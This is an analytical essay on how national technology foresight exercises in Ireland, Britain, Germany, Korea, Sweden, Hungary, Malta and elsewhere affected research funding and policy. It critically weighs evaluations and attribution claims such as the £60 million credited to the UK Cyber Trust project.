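Foresight probably deserves most of the credit for the separate fund for these two subjects, and for the department that ran it. Its effect on total research spending is much harder to judge. If ministers would otherwise have spent the money on roads or tax cuts, nearly all of it was additional research spending, but if they would have given it to the universities as general research funding, hardly any was. The parallel IR£550 million suggests that a fair amount of the money was not additional.

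### What the money did for Irish research

SFI started slowly. Its first director general, William Harris, a chemist who had spent 20 years at America's National Science Foundation, arrived in September 2001, eighteen months after the launch. The journalist Dick Ahlstrom, in *A green field of dreams come true*, reports that Harris was surprised by how much academics distrusted the new body, given that it was based on a thorough foresight exercise. So the exercise had not persuaded many of the researchers who were supposed to benefit. By the time Harris left in 2006, SFI had committed €555 million, or 86 per cent of the €646 million it was promised, to 830 awards.

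An international panel under the materials scientist Richard Brook examined SFI's first five years. Brook (2005), in *Science Foundation Ireland*, called SFI "a most positive driving force for change in the Irish research system". *Science Foundation Ireland achieved impressive progress in five years, review finds*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, reports that annual funding rose from €10 million in 2001 to €121 million in 2005 and supported 163 research groups with more than 1,150 researchers. Scientists who had come from laboratories abroad led 34 of the groups. These are large changes for a small country, and they are evidence about SFI's funding. The panel did not estimate how many groups would have found support elsewhere, and Forfás, which commissioned the review, had been SFI's parent body.

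Three years later the consultants Indecon reviewed SFI for the government. According to the transcript of a committee hearing, the Oireachtas' *Value for Money Review* (2008), they thought it was too early to judge the economic effects, and SFI's new director general, Frank Gannon, who had sat on the group that designed the foundation, counted at least 20 places where they had said so. Indecon made one direct claim about additionality, that SFI's large research centres would be unlikely to exist in Ireland without its funding. Companies had to contribute a quarter of the cost of these centres in cash or in kind.

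At the same hearing, an official partly attributed a rise in foreign investment to SFI and the university research programme. Research projects that IDA Ireland supported were worth €140 million in 2004, €260 million in 2005 and almost €470 million in 2006. But Ireland had also introduced a tax credit for company research in 2004, which could account for much of the rise. ICSTI had suggested such a credit in its foresight overview, so foresight may have had some influence here too, although the idea was common enough in other countries that Irish officials could easily have thought of it without a panel.

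The best recent evidence on quality comes from Ó Colgáin (2026), *An FWCI decomposition of Science Foundation Ireland funding*. The study covers 3,243 publications from 148 SFI awards made between 2012 and 2016, worth €210 million in total, and compares each publication's citations with the world average for papers of the same year, field and type. The SFI papers averaged 1.43, where 1 is the world average, and about two-thirds of the awards beat the international median. By then SFI had limited its support to research with potential economic or social benefits, so the restriction at least did not stop its scientists from producing work that others cited.

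That result should be discounted somewhat. The calculation leaves out the 9 per cent of papers with almost no citations, and including them would lower the average to about 1.3. The awards went mostly to senior professors, whose work would probably have attracted attention whoever funded it. Ó Colgáin had no comparison group of similar Irish scientists without SFI money, and studied awards made more than a decade after the foresight exercise.

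In 2017, the Department of Jobs, Enterprise and Innovation (DJEI), the successor to Harney's department, still traced its policy back to foresight. Its *Review of Capital Expenditure on Research, Development and Innovation (2000-2016)* (2017) labels the years 1998 to 2005 the "Technology Foresight" phase. It reports that Ireland had climbed to tenth in the world for citations and had 9.6 researchers for every thousand workers, compared with 7.4 in the EU. It also acknowledges that deadweight, meaning results that would have happened without the support, is hard to measure in research programmes.

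The fund tied to Ireland's foresight exercise was a big increase in public research spending from a very low base, but the country stayed near the low end afterwards. In 2015 the government's research budget was 0.29 per cent of GDP, less than half the EU's 0.62 per cent. Multinational profits inflate Irish GDP, but the budget was still only 0.36 per cent of gross national product, which excludes those profits.

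ICSTI's deeper aim was to give foreign companies a reason to stay. In 1999 about 200 of the 1,000 multinationals in Ireland did some research there. DJEI's review found that 53 per cent of foreign-owned firms spent nothing on research, development or innovation, so 47 per cent spent something. The definitions differ slightly, but the share seems to have more than doubled. History Ireland's *The appliance of science* criticises the whole policy for neglecting the applied research and technical development that would have helped Irish-owned industry. Such neglect would be a natural result of consulting Intel, Ericsson and university geneticists about the country's needs.

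### Luxembourg, South Korea and Germany

Luxembourg's National Research Fund ran a foresight exercise in 2006 and 2007 and used the results to choose the themes of its main grant programme, which opened in 2008. The themes included innovation in services, new materials, biomedical research and the sustainable use of resources. The government had already chosen to expand the public research budget, which grew several-fold from almost nothing, when it created the fund in 1999 and the country's first university in 2003. The exercise therefore affected how the money was divided but had very little effect on the total. The fund still had a real choice of themes, because a new programme has no existing grant-holders with a claim on next year's budget.

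South Korea's Framework Act on Science and Technology of 2001 requires the government to carry out regular foresight exercises, and officials use the results in the country's five-year science plans. In one round they cut about 200 candidate technologies to 90 national priorities. The law keeps the exercise on schedule and ensures that planners expect the results, whoever is minister, but it does not set how much money a priority should receive. The 90 priorities also cover so much of applied science that they invite the same relabelling as in Britain.

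Korea's total spending on research and development, public and private, reached 4.25 per cent of GDP in 2015, the highest share in DJEI's international comparison and roughly double its level in 2000. Companies did most of the research. Successive Korean governments had backed research as a route to industrial growth since long before 2001, so the law explains the form of the plans much better than it explains the growth in spending.

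Germany's research budget was already large when its federal research ministry began the Futur exercise in 2001. Participants, who included many people from outside science, developed "lead visions", broad goals such as understanding how people think or staying healthy throughout life. In 2004 the ministry provided money for research on them. Futur's sponsor thus controlled funds of its own and could act without persuading another department, but it could also choose visions that suited its existing programmes. (A later programme evaluation looked at how well Futur worked as a process.)

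In the ministry's next exercise, which began in 2007, the organisers looked for subjects that fell between the ministry's existing departments. One was cooperation between people and technology, and the ministry set up a new department for it. This may matter more than a single round of grants, since a department has staff who can write directed calls every year and defend the subject when budgets are tight. It is less certain how far the exercise caused this change, because Germany's population was ageing and the ministry was likely to take an interest sooner or later in technology that helps old people live independently.

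### The American lists

In 1990 the US Congress required the White House to report on national critical technologies every two years, and the first report appeared in 1991. The Departments of Defense and Commerce drew up their own lists. None of the lists came with funding, and the law did not oblige any agency to spend more on a listed technology. George H. W. Bush's administration disliked anything resembling industrial policy, and the United States had no single science budget that a list could guide. Each agency negotiated its research spending with its own committees in Congress. The reports continued until the late 1990s but produced no recognisable shift in federal research spending.

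Korea and the United States both had a law, so the legal duty cannot explain the difference between them. Korean officials were preparing a national plan at the same time and needed priorities to put in it, while American officials had no such plan.

### Foresight or a growing budget?

Harper concluded that foresight is most useful when its sponsors have strong links to senior policy-makers and when its advice arrives in time for a decision. Ireland met both conditions, and Korea's law meets the second. In Luxembourg and Germany, the sponsor itself held research money. All four countries also had an organisation ready to receive the priorities, whether a new foundation, a grant programme or a ministry.

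Britain's Office of Science and Technology also held research money, but it had to take most of what it spent on priorities from other researchers. Ireland and Luxembourg were adding money quickly, so they could fund new subjects without closing old ones. Budget growth probably explains the size of their new programmes better than foresight does. The best evidence for this in Ireland is that the universities received an equal sum.

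Growth cannot explain why half of Ireland's new research money went to a foundation for two technologies. Foresight is a good explanation, but the industrial lobby for those technologies is nearly as good a one. The German cases also suggest that a foresight exercise can have some effect on a mature budget when the ministry that pays for it is willing to reorganise itself.

Ireland kept setting research priorities after its economic growth ended. According to Ó Colgáin, SFI stopped supporting research for its own sake after the 2008 financial crisis and required the prospect of an economic benefit. SFI had begun by adding computing and biotechnology to the country's research, but it now excluded some subjects, and the scientists who worked on them had to look for money elsewhere.

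## Impact reviews of single-subject projects in the UK after 2002

While Ireland was building a foundation around two priority technologies, the British government stopped ranking technologies. The programme it had relaunched in 1999 still relied on broad panels, and this second round ended early, Miles reports in *UK Foresight*. The two rounds produced 92 reports and involved up to 40 officials and about 500 panel members, according to slides by the chief scientific adviser, David King, published by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2003). The science minister, Lord Sainsbury, said in Times Higher Education's *Public will join science forum* (2002) that the early projects had covered topics too big to produce useful conclusions.

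From April 2002, a staff of 25 ran projects on three or four subjects at a time. According to Hansard's *Foresight Round*, ministers planned to choose the subjects by having King ask leading innovators from industry and universities for about a dozen ideas, followed by a wide consultation. The resulting dozen, listed in Wired-Gov's *Science and Technology Challenges of the Future* (2002), included intelligent search engines. Another, brain science and drugs, became a project.

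Each project also gained a sponsor, a minister from the department most concerned, who chaired a group of interested parties. The group agreed an action plan when the project reported and met again a year later to check progress. The research teams supplied evidence and scenarios but avoided formal recommendations, so that no department would feel outsiders were giving it orders.

Georghiou, Keenan and Miles (2010), in *Assessing the impact of the UK's evolving national foresight programme*, describe a change from a broad tool for setting priorities and building networks to separate projects that reached across government. The 1994 panels had compared subjects with one another, however badly, but nobody did so after 2002. Miles records the criticism that the new programme failed to help set priorities across science policy as a whole. A project on flooding could show that flooding deserved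 attention, but not that it deserved money more than robotics did. Attribution claims became easier to check, however, because a single subject involves only a few departments and grant programmes.

### How the London School of Economics ranked eight projects

In early 2008 Foresight, by then the name of both the programme and the unit that ran it, asked a team at the London School of Economics (LSE) what eight of its projects had achieved. The team delivered its report, *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008), that May, and the government at first kept it confidential.

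The review team interviewed about 50 people who had worked on the projects or might have used the results, and ran web surveys. People who take part in a project tend to speak well of it, so it helps that the team also collected evidence beyond interviews and surveys. They searched Google for each report, with separate searches of the whole web, government sites and university sites. They read the first 100 results (300 for government sites) and recorded what kind of organisation had mentioned the report, how fully it had discussed it, and whether the tone was favourable. They also counted press mentions and read the reviews that Foresight carried out a year after each project.

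| Project and year of report | LSE verdict on impact | Money the LSE team linked to it | Press mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tackling Obesities, 2007 | Major in most sectors | £784,000 a year for a National Obesity Observatory | 89 |
| Future Flooding, 2004 | Major in most sectors | Part of a rise in the flood budget | 70 |
| Infectious Diseases, 2006 | Major but uneven | £1.5 million over three years for a disease-testing device | 6 |
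| Brain Science, Addiction and Drugs, 2005 | Major but uneven | None found | 11 |
| Cognitive Systems, 2003 | Moderate | About £60,000 for a research network, and some grant calls | 12 |
| Intelligent Infrastructure, 2006 | Moderate | About £1.6 million for transport research | 3 |
| Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention, 2004 | Moderate | Influence on a computing programme, no sum given | 9 |
| Exploiting the Electromagnetic Spectrum, 2004 | Low or uncertain | None specified | 13 |

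The ranking depends heavily on mentions, which show that people had heard of a report but not that they had acted on it. Brain Science is in the second group because many departments and universities mentioned it, although the interviews found hardly any specific results. Tackling Obesities had been out for only seven months when the LSE team reported. Interviewees said interest in obesity was at a "frenzied peak" when it appeared, so its score partly reflects the popularity of the subject.

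The survey is even weaker evidence. Most respondents were academic scientists, who gain when the government takes an interest in their field, and the published text gives their number only as the placeholder "XX". About half of them agreed that the Foresight model worked well, and about one in ten disagreed. But the LSE team reported that it had struggled to find specific, major effects on government for four of the eight projects, even though it was working for Foresight, which makes its positive findings about the others easier to believe.

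The sums are small except for flooding. The evidence that Foresight made a difference is strongest for the testing device, because a senior government scientist said that the plant-disease team would not have thought of it without spending time with specialists in animal and human disease. The obesity money is harder to attribute to Foresight. Lead researchers on the project also chaired panels that oversaw the government's obesity strategy, which came out three months later, but an official admitted that it was difficult to separate Foresight's effect from that of growing attention to obesity.

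The lowest-ranked project, on the electromagnetic spectrum, looked for commercial uses of light and radio waves. Havas and colleagues, drawing on a 2006 programme evaluation by Manchester researchers, write that it had some influence on funding calls from the research councils and the Department of Trade and Industry, but that the response from researchers was disappointing. Even when a funder sets aside money for a subject, too few researchers may have good proposals. The Manchester team also found that the post-2002 projects mostly led public funders to add new areas of work to existing programmes, and seldom to start new ones.

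### Cognitive Systems

The first project after the relaunch was on cognitive systems, an area of research close to AI. Participants defined these as natural or artificial systems that process information to perceive, learn, reason, decide, communicate or act, which includes both brains and robot software. According to Foresight's *Where brains meet technology*, the project's closing overview, brain scientists and computer scientists had mostly worked apart for a decade or more, partly because early AI had relied on over-simple ideas about the brain and had disappointed people. The project was to find out whether the two groups now had enough in common to work together.

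John Taylor, the Director General of the Research Councils, directed the project. He was closer to the bodies that award research grants than the leader of any foresight panel in the 1990s. Between April 2002 and November 2003 the organisers held seven workshops and two conferences for 352 experts and other interested people. They commissioned 11 reviews of fast-moving topics and asked teams from both fields to write four "grand challenges", research agendas too large for any single group. The challenges covered memory, how animals and machines work out where they are, rhythmic activity in the brain, and speech and language. A conference of scientists supported three of them and rejected one.

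The work had cost £355,000 by the end of 2004, against a budget of £250,000, according to Foresight (2004). The organisers said they had not set out to influence funding decisions, but also that they had laid down "important markers for funding agencies".

After the project ended, more than 150 scientists took part in five further workshops to see whether they could write joint proposals, with no promise of money. Meanwhile the Wellcome Trust, a large medical research charity, offered to pay for research on cognitive systems if someone else matched its contribution. Foresight took this offer to the research councils, and four of them joined the Trust in issuing a highlight notice, an announcement that funders would particularly like proposals on a subject, usually with no fixed sum set aside. They asked for cross-disciplinary proposals in response to the project and had received 15 by December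 2004.

The notice was a direct reply to the project, but it is less certain how much research followed from it. A highlight notice normally leaves proposals to compete for money the councils already have, so any grants probably displaced others. Foresight's review came too early to show how many of the 15 succeeded, and the LSE team gave no figure either. Wellcome's offer may have mattered as much as the scientists' enthusiasm, because a research council has to explain why it turned down matching money from a charity, and a panel report creates no such obligation.

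A new pool of referees may also have helped, though this change was less visible. Proposals that combine two disciplines often do badly in peer review because each reviewer understands only half of the work and finds it unadventurous by the standards of their own field. Foresight gave the councils a list of 60 referees who had taken part in the project and knew something of both disciplines. This changed who judged the proposals without earmarking any money, and it is cheap enough for any funder to copy.

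Foresight admitted that it had "not prepared for its success" and had set aside no money for follow-up work from the project that needed a small initial grant. EPSRC, the engineering research council, did give about £60,000 to Memories for Life, a network led by people from the project, and one of them told the LSE team that Foresight had "kickstarted" it. Another interviewee said that the councils had shown early commitment to a full interdisciplinary programme, but that this "did not really happen as we might have wanted".

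Several people told the LSE team that Foresight should not dictate what the research councils funded, and one said that any prior claim on their budgets would put the cart before the horse. The team suggested that Foresight should instead keep 30 to 40 per cent of each project's budget for follow-up, possibly with matching funds from departments. On a project the size of Cognitive Systems, that would have been little more than £100,000, enough for a few studentships or a network but not for a research programme.

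### Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention, and its £60 million

Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention, a project sponsored by the Home Office that reported in June 2004, is the most similar of the eight to AI safety. It examined what could go wrong with a fast-spreading digital technology and how people could come to trust it. With the research institute RAND Europe, the organisers wrote three scenarios for 2018 that differed in how government, companies and citizens shared responsibility for security and privacy. They concluded that no purely technical fix existed and called for new forms of governance, better contact between business and government, and more training.

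Foresight's *Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention Mid-Term Review*, which covers November 2005 to January 2009 and some later events, makes the largest claim for any of the new projects' influence on research funding. It reports that since 2004 the research councils had credited the project, "directly or indirectly", with influencing about £60 million of research funding. This included three calls for proposals that led to 30 research projects, three networks and six feasibility studies. A footnote adds that not all of these research projects seem to relate specifically to the project's key themes.

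Foresight's own follow-up team did the review. It identified about 230 experts, including the project's 18 advisers and the nine people who had led its scientific reviews, and contacted about 140 of them. Some 30 per cent replied, or about 42 people. Those who remembered the project fondly or had received grants as a result of it were probably more likely to reply. The team then discussed its first findings with Brian Collins, who had led the project's advisory group. All contributions were anonymous, so readers cannot tell which council official supplied the £60 million figure or how the official arrived at it.

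*Cyber trust and crime prevention* (2006), Foresight's review of the project's first year, lists £0.7 million of EPSRC grants as a result of the project. EPSRC had chosen those grants in a 2003 call, before the project's report existed. The project could still have influenced the choice if council officials heard about the work before the findings were published. The review also notes that information technology as a whole had received about a third of £230 million in government innovation support, or roughly £77 million, but only an unknown part of that related to cyber security.

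The claim of influence is weaker for DIRC, a six-year programme on dependable computer systems that EPSRC funded at five universities. The LSE team wrote that interviewees had confirmed that Cyber Trust helped to shape DIRC, and Foresight listed the programme as an example of Cyber Trust's influence on funding. But by Foresight's own account DIRC started in 2000, two years before the relaunch and four before the report. DIRC's field probably influenced Cyber Trust more than the reverse, since Cyber Trust had commissioned a scientific review of dependable systems from people in that field. Foresight could at most have affected DIRC's last two years and the two projects that continued its work, one of which began in 2006.

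Neither case reduces the £60 million by much, because £0.7 million is a small part of it and Foresight gave no figure for DIRC. There is more doubt about the programmes for which Foresight did give figures.

| Programme | Sum | Connection with Cyber Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Economy, three research hubs | £36 million | Uses of digital technology in general |
| Digital Economy, up to five doctoral training centres | Up to £30 million | Uses of digital technology in general |
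| Two innovation and knowledge centres | £20 million | One centre, worth at least £10 million, worked on cyber security |
| Ensuring Privacy and Consent | £10 million | Close to the project's themes |
| Detecting Terrorist Activity | At least £3 million | Cyber security was among the topics |

These add up to £99 million, so the £60 million cannot include them all, and Foresight did not explain which ones it left out. Without the two Digital Economy items, the list comes to £33 million. At least £27 million of the £60 million must therefore come from Digital Economy, which covered every aspect of business, society and government, or from grants that Foresight did not itemise. The project supplied part of the argument for Digital Economy, but the councils would very probably have had such a programme without the project.

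A stricter count would include only the privacy research, the cyber security centre in Belfast and the work on detecting terrorists, which come to about £23 million over several years. Even these had other likely causes. Britain's data protection regulator called 2008 "the year of data breaches and data losses", and the London bombings of 2005 gave the councils ample reason to fund terrorism research regardless of Foresight. Cyber Trust may have added a few million pounds to spending on these subjects or almost nothing, and the review does not show which.

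In its conclusions, Foresight attributed the £60 million largely to the project's part in shaping applications for responsive-mode funding, but nearly everything on its list is a directed call or a named programme. The responsive-mode effect is still plausible. A research council official said that proposals had a better chance if they could show that the work would matter outside universities, and that a Foresight report helped applicants argue this. The official called the effect "indirect, but very real". Its size depends on what applicants would have cited otherwise. Cyber security was already in the news, so most of them could probably have found another official document that made the same point.

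### Why government departments dropped the findings

Cyber Trust had much less impact on government departments, its main intended audience. The Cabinet Office planned six workshops to apply the scenarios to policies such as road charging and data protection, but held only three. The Home Office ran another, on the electronic tracking of offenders. Most departments then put the work aside, and Foresight concluded that the project's impact on them had not been satisfactory.

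Foresight mainly blamed staff turnover. Four years after publication, few of the officials who had been the main contacts were still in the same job or even the same policy area. Most of their successors had never heard of the project and had little time to read an old report. The sponsoring minister also changed, from Paul Goggins to Andy Burnham, within about a year of the launch. Research councils have turnover too, but their grant-holders remember why they applied and want the programme to continue, whereas no one in the Home Office had a job or a budget that depended on Cyber Trust.

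In 2004 Foresight did not yet have a dedicated follow-up team. Members of a project team might spare a little time for follow-up before they moved on to the next subject, and otherwise it fell to the academic experts. In its review of Cognitive Systems that December, Foresight wrote that every later project now had a plan and a budget for aftercare. Cyber Trust was one of these projects, but Foresight later reported that its follow-up had been extremely limited.

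The project's organisers also could not recruit a representative of the financial sector, and they finished most of their research just before cybercrime changed in a way they had not foreseen. Several contributors to the review suggested that the government might have avoided the data losses of 2008 if it had put the findings at the heart of its policy, but this gives the report too much credit. Officials who had read it would have learned that trust and governance mattered, but they would not have found a rule against posting unencrypted discs.

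Foresight noticed that its review enquiries seemed to have set off "a flurry of interest" in the Home Office in 2009, and then counted two Home Office initiatives of that year as evidence of the project's lasting relevance. The project may deserve some of the credit, but the timing suggests that much of it belongs to the reviewers who got back in touch. If so, regular reminders in 2005 and 2006 might have kept the findings in use at a fairly small cost.

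### What flooding had that the others lacked

*Future Flooding* came from the same unit, used similar workshops and scenarios, and also contained no formal recommendations. But a ministry was already spending money on flooding every year and was about to decide how much more to spend.

Severe floods in 2000 had alarmed the government. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) and the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, were already modelling the danger when the project began in 2002. Water Power Magazine's *Foresight to tackle future UK floods* reported that Elliot Morley, Defra's minister for flood defence, described the project at its launch as a further input to a programme that already cost over $600 million a year. Morley then chaired the group of interested parties. According to Hansard's *Flood and Coastal Defences*, he promised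 MPs that the group would meet after a year to monitor progress. Foresight's published action plan gave each task an owner and a completion date, and one task was to refine the estimates of future funding needs.

The research team also produced figures that officials could use. Foresight's *Future Flooding* summary of April 2004 valued the property and other assets at risk at more than £200 billion. If policy stayed the same, yearly damage could reach £27 billion by the 2080s in the worst of four scenarios. A mixture of engineering, land management and other measures could hold it to about £2 billion. The extra engineered defences would cost around £70 billion over 80 years, or less than £1 billion a year. One official told the LSE team that the work had helped to quantify the spending required, and another said that the Treasury ignored funding requests without this kind of evidence. Cyber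 Trust's scenarios let a department test its plans but did not include a spending figure it could request.

In March 2005, eleven months after the project reported, the government published a new flood strategy, *Making Space for Water*. Many people had worked on both. A policy official told the LSE team that Foresight had been "30 to 40 per cent significant" among the research behind the strategy. Much of the other research came from Defra and the Environment Agency, whose models the Foresight team had borrowed and extended. Another official said that without Foresight the department would eventually have done the work, but less thoroughly. On this evidence, the project brought the work forward and improved it.

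The LSE team gave three versions of the claim about money. In one, the Treasury raised flood spending from £500 million to £800 million a year. In another, it raised spending by £200 million, to £800 million over three years. In the third, spending rose from £300 million to £450 million for England alone. Most likely, annual spending was to rise by £200 million, from £600 million to £800 million, by the end of a three-year period, and somebody confused the yearly figure with the total. The LSE team dated the decision to 2005, but in May 2008 it still described the increase as being for "the next three years". If the Treasury decided in 2007, the severe floods of that summer would be a strong rival explanation for the increase.

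None of the LSE team's interviewees thought Foresight alone had produced the extra money, although most agreed that it had played an integral part. According to Havas and colleagues' summary of the Manchester programme evaluation, Treasury officials said the project had made an important contribution to the 2004 spending review, which kept flood funding at the high level set in 2002. On that account, the project's first effect was to protect an increase that ministers had agreed before the project had any results. If the Treasury would otherwise have cut the budget, protecting it can be fully additional, but a comparison of spending before and after would not show this.

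Defra was not an eager client at first. Some researchers thought it was merely tolerating the project and that the Environment Agency had lobbied to do the work itself, although others did not remember it that way. The project cost about £1 million, three times as much as a typical study by the National Audit Office, which checks government spending. A senior official said, "I don't think we would have spent that much." So the department that gained most would probably not have commissioned the work, which is a fair argument for having a central unit pay for it. Foresight's *Flood and coastal defence mid term review* reports that many stakeholders still found the project valuable more than six years after publication.

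Flooding is a less encouraging precedent for research portfolios than it looks. The Treasury's money was for managing flood risk, which mostly means building and maintaining defences, so little of it can have reached researchers. The LSE team listed "impetus" for the Flood Risk Management Research Consortium, a network of universities and public bodies that EPSRC helped to fund, among the project's impacts. By the team's own account, however, the consortium dated from 1999, and several of its members sat on the Foresight project's core team. The project did strengthen the consortium's case when EPSRC renewed its funding in 2007, but the consortium was already well organised and its members had helped to write the report.

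## Surveys and interviews on networks, industry and policy thinking

The flood researchers already knew one another before Foresight consulted them, and grant records could not show what the project added to their contacts. Finding out whether people met, learned something or changed their minds because of a foresight exercise requires asking them, and few governments have paid for that. When Havas and colleagues compared the evidence in 2010, they could use programme evaluations from only four countries. These were the British study of the post-2002 projects and evaluations of foresight in Hungary, Malta and Sweden, the last covering the second Swedish round. Germany's research ministry had also commissioned an evaluation of Futur, but it remained unpublished apart from a short account in a journal.

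| Exercise | Programme evaluation | Who did it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1997–2001 | 2004 | International panel | Interviews and 62 survey replies |
| Malta, 2002–04 | 2005 | Two foresight researchers | Results set against five success criteria |
| Sweden, 2002–04 | 2005 | Technopolis, a consultancy | Interviews, including with civil servants |
| Germany's Futur, 2001–05 | 2003 | Panel of German and foreign experts | A modified form of peer review |

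The timing of these evaluations limits what any of them could find. The panel judged Futur while it was only half complete, and only the Hungarian panel waited more than about a year after the exercise ended. Government policy usually takes longer than that to change.

The evaluators also came from a small circle. Luke Georghiou sat on the Hungarian panel, helped to assess Malta's exercise and co-wrote the published account of Futur. Jennifer Cassingena Harper, who wrote the 2013 Nesta review, worked with him on the Hungarian and Maltese studies and was employed by the Malta Council for Science and Technology. Kerstin Cuhls, Georghiou's co-author on Futur, worked for one of the institutes that ran it. They understood foresight far better than an outside auditor would have, but they were unlikely to conclude that it was not worthwhile. Technopolis was somewhat separate from this group. Its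 advice had led Norway's research council to take up foresight, according to Norges forskningsråd (2006), so it is unlikely to have criticised the Swedish exercise out of hostility to the method.

### Policy thinking in Hungary and Malta

Hungary ran the first full national foresight programme in a former communist economy, with a steering group and seven panels on subjects from health to transport. It was meant to set technological priorities and link industry, universities and government. Survey respondents thought it had mainly changed attitudes, and gave the highest ratings to longer-term perspectives and more work across disciplines. They rated its effects on the original objectives as quite weak, particularly its influence on the research directions of industry and the public sector.

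Sixty-two replies are too few for precise percentages. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and people who answer such surveys are rarely a random sample. Those who reply probably tend to like the programme, so their low opinion of its effect on research is more believable than their praise for its effect on attitudes.

The panel also looked at government documents, which are better evidence than memory. Papers on transport, health, the environment and information technology contained foresight recommendations, sometimes word for word. After the panel had finished, the government relied heavily on the programme's "macro visions", sketches of the country's possible futures, in the National Development Plan for 2004–2006, and referred to them again in its first science and innovation strategy in 2007. The panel described the programme's reports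 as a "reservoir of knowledge" that officials used because they knew someone who had taken part, or because they had a usable text at hand while drafting. Ministries carried out few of the recommendations, partly because the government changed and nobody championed them.

A copied passage shows that an official found it useful, but the policy might have been the same without it. *The Impact of Selected Foresight Studies* (Rader, 2003) repeats a common finding about technology-assessment reports, which parliaments commission on the effects of new technologies. Decision-makers use these reports mainly to find arguments for positions they already hold, and Hungarian officials may have done the same. Hungary was also about to join the European Union and, like Ireland a few years earlier, needed a development plan, so somebody would have written a vision for that plan anyway.

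Malta was in the same position, and its exercise was much smaller. The best-documented part was a pilot on information technology and education, meant to produce a vision of Malta in 2010. Its organisers named five success criteria, which too few exercises do, including scenarios good enough to publish, participants from outside the usual group, and changes to the text of the national development plan. Harper and Georghiou concluded that the pilot had met its objectives. They also credited foresight with identifying weaknesses that a new research and innovation programme then addressed. But the strategy behind that programme covered 2003 to 2006 and the foresight exercise ran until 2004, so officials must have written at least part of the strategy while the exercise was still running.

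Some panel members went on to organise foresight exercises on children, theatre and tourism. These are among the clearest cases of additionality in the literature, since a foresight exercise on theatre, for example, seems very unlikely to have happened otherwise. However, there is no sign that these exercises produced more research.

Havas and colleagues suggest that foresight is more visible in countries that have few other ways of making research policy. This fits the figures for public research spending in 2003, which was 0.19 per cent of GDP in Malta and 0.62 per cent in Hungary, compared with 1.02 per cent in Sweden, where foresight competed with many other sources of advice.

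### Two accounts of what happened in Sweden

Eight organisations sponsored Sweden's second foresight round, which cost €1.7 million, according to the European Commission's *The European Foresight Monitoring Network* (2008), a collection of short case studies. The sponsors included the employers' confederation, the trade union confederation and the country's main research council. The panels listed more than 500 fields of technology and knowledge and chose the 100 in which Sweden seemed best placed, using measures such as scientific articles and patents. A 12-member panel then wrote a report on national strategy.

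As Havas and colleagues summarise it, the Technopolis study found little sign that the foresight exercise had directly influenced political decisions. The exercise's report arrived too late for officials to use it for the Research Bill, which sets out the government's research policy. Civil servants said that the organisers had marketed the results poorly and that they themselves had no time to read piles of similar documents. The recommendations were also too broad for any one ministry to carry out.

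Some readers thought the strategy report was party-political, which is understandable given that it called on Swedes to decide which health and education services individuals should pay for themselves, and advocated taxes and benefits that encouraged people to work. According to Li, Kang and Lee in *Developing the evaluation framework of technology foresight program*, the government also regarded the industrial organisations' sponsorship as a lobbying device.

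Harper's Nesta review gives a very different account. It reports that the same programme evaluation identified "a major shift in national research policy" towards applied research, along with larger concentrations of effort and better coordination of funding. If that were right, Sweden would be one of the strongest cases of foresight changing a research portfolio.

Havas and colleagues are almost certainly right about the second round. They explain why the results had so little effect and cite pages of the Technopolis report for several points, though not for the lack of direct influence itself, whereas Harper gives no details of the shift. Li and colleagues also describe little direct influence. Their account is not fully independent, because part of it comes from an earlier paper by two of Havas's co-authors. But they also draw on two other researchers, who report that Technopolis criticised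 the exercise for unclear objectives and a poorly developed idea of how it would have an effect. The exercise's report also came too late for the Research Bill, so it could hardly have redirected national research policy by the following year.

The major shift may belong to the first round, which ended in 2000. Harper's other source for the claim is a 2006 talk by Lennart Lübeck on the lessons of both rounds. Lübeck had represented the Swedish programme abroad and co-written a paper that called its first round "a successful project" and its follow-up better than expected, especially in the government's research priorities. Sweden also reorganised its research-funding agencies in 2001, between the two rounds. Harper may therefore have attached the organisers' view of the first round to an independent study of the second. Or the review may present a recommendation as a result, since the 2004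 strategy report urged Sweden to concentrate its resources. Either way, the attribution claim has no independent support.

### Whether the networks last

Nearly everyone who took part in the Swedish exercise told Technopolis that they enjoyed it and learned from it. Their personal networks had grown greatly, and some expected this to help their careers. Participants in Sweden's first round had praised the networking too. Networking benefits are the most consistent finding in the literature, and people can judge their own contacts better than the causes of a government decision.

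The finding is also modest. Technopolis asked participants within about a year, when the contacts were fresh. Many of them were already prominent in a small country and would probably have met some of the others anyway. Enjoyment is weak evidence that participants later wrote grant applications together.

The Hungarian panel questioned respondents three years after the programme ended. They named changes in outlook as the main effects and rated the results as weak against the original objectives, which had included contacts between industry, universities and government. This may mean that contacts fade without joint work to sustain them. The comparison is weak evidence, since the two countries differed in many ways and the panels did not ask the same questions.

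Havas and colleagues believe that the survival of these networks depends largely on funding after the exercise, and cite Britain as their example. They admit that researchers know little about whether participants stay in touch. The British experience mostly supports their view. The Cognitive Systems scientists kept meeting for a while with no promise of funds, but the network that formed afterwards had a grant. Anyone who counts networks as a benefit of foresight should therefore include the cost of keeping them going. The money might also have created much the same network without the foresight exercise, since research councils regularly pay strangers to form one. Nobody seems to have compared networks funded with and without a foresight exercise.

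### Company priorities

The evidence that foresight exercises affected company research is very weak, even though several had industrial sponsors or panels full of managers. Respondents in Hungary rated influence on industry's research directions among the lowest of the effects. In Britain, the Manchester researchers who studied the post-2002 projects found only anecdotes from company participants who had thought the events interesting. They noted that companies had a smaller role in these projects than before, and that any influence on a firm's plans would not appear in public documents.

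German firms were openly dissatisfied with Futur. It cost €2–3 million a year and was unusually open to participants. About 1,250 experts had taken part by its third round, and anyone could apply to join. Participants narrowed a long list of subjects to between 12 and 20 at workshops, and a final vote selected two to four of these. An expert panel in 2003 thought that Futur was meeting its aims of opening up policy-making and finding new research themes, and recommended that it continue with wider involvement and its own budget. The ministry created a fund the next year, but Harper reports that Futur ended in 2005 with a modest impact and that the overall verdict was critical, "particularly from firms". Companies were presumably more interested in Futur's results than in how well the process worked, which is what the panel had judged.

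Meissner's *Results and Impact of National Foresight-Studies* draws on a questionnaire sent to the leaders of national foresight projects in 38 countries, of whom 35 replied, and on interviews in four countries. National governments were the most important users of the results. Research-funding agencies also valued them highly, but universities hardly used them. National studies meant less to companies because they covered much more than any one firm cared about. This finding is probably accurate, since it came largely from people who run foresight exercises and would have liked to report the opposite.

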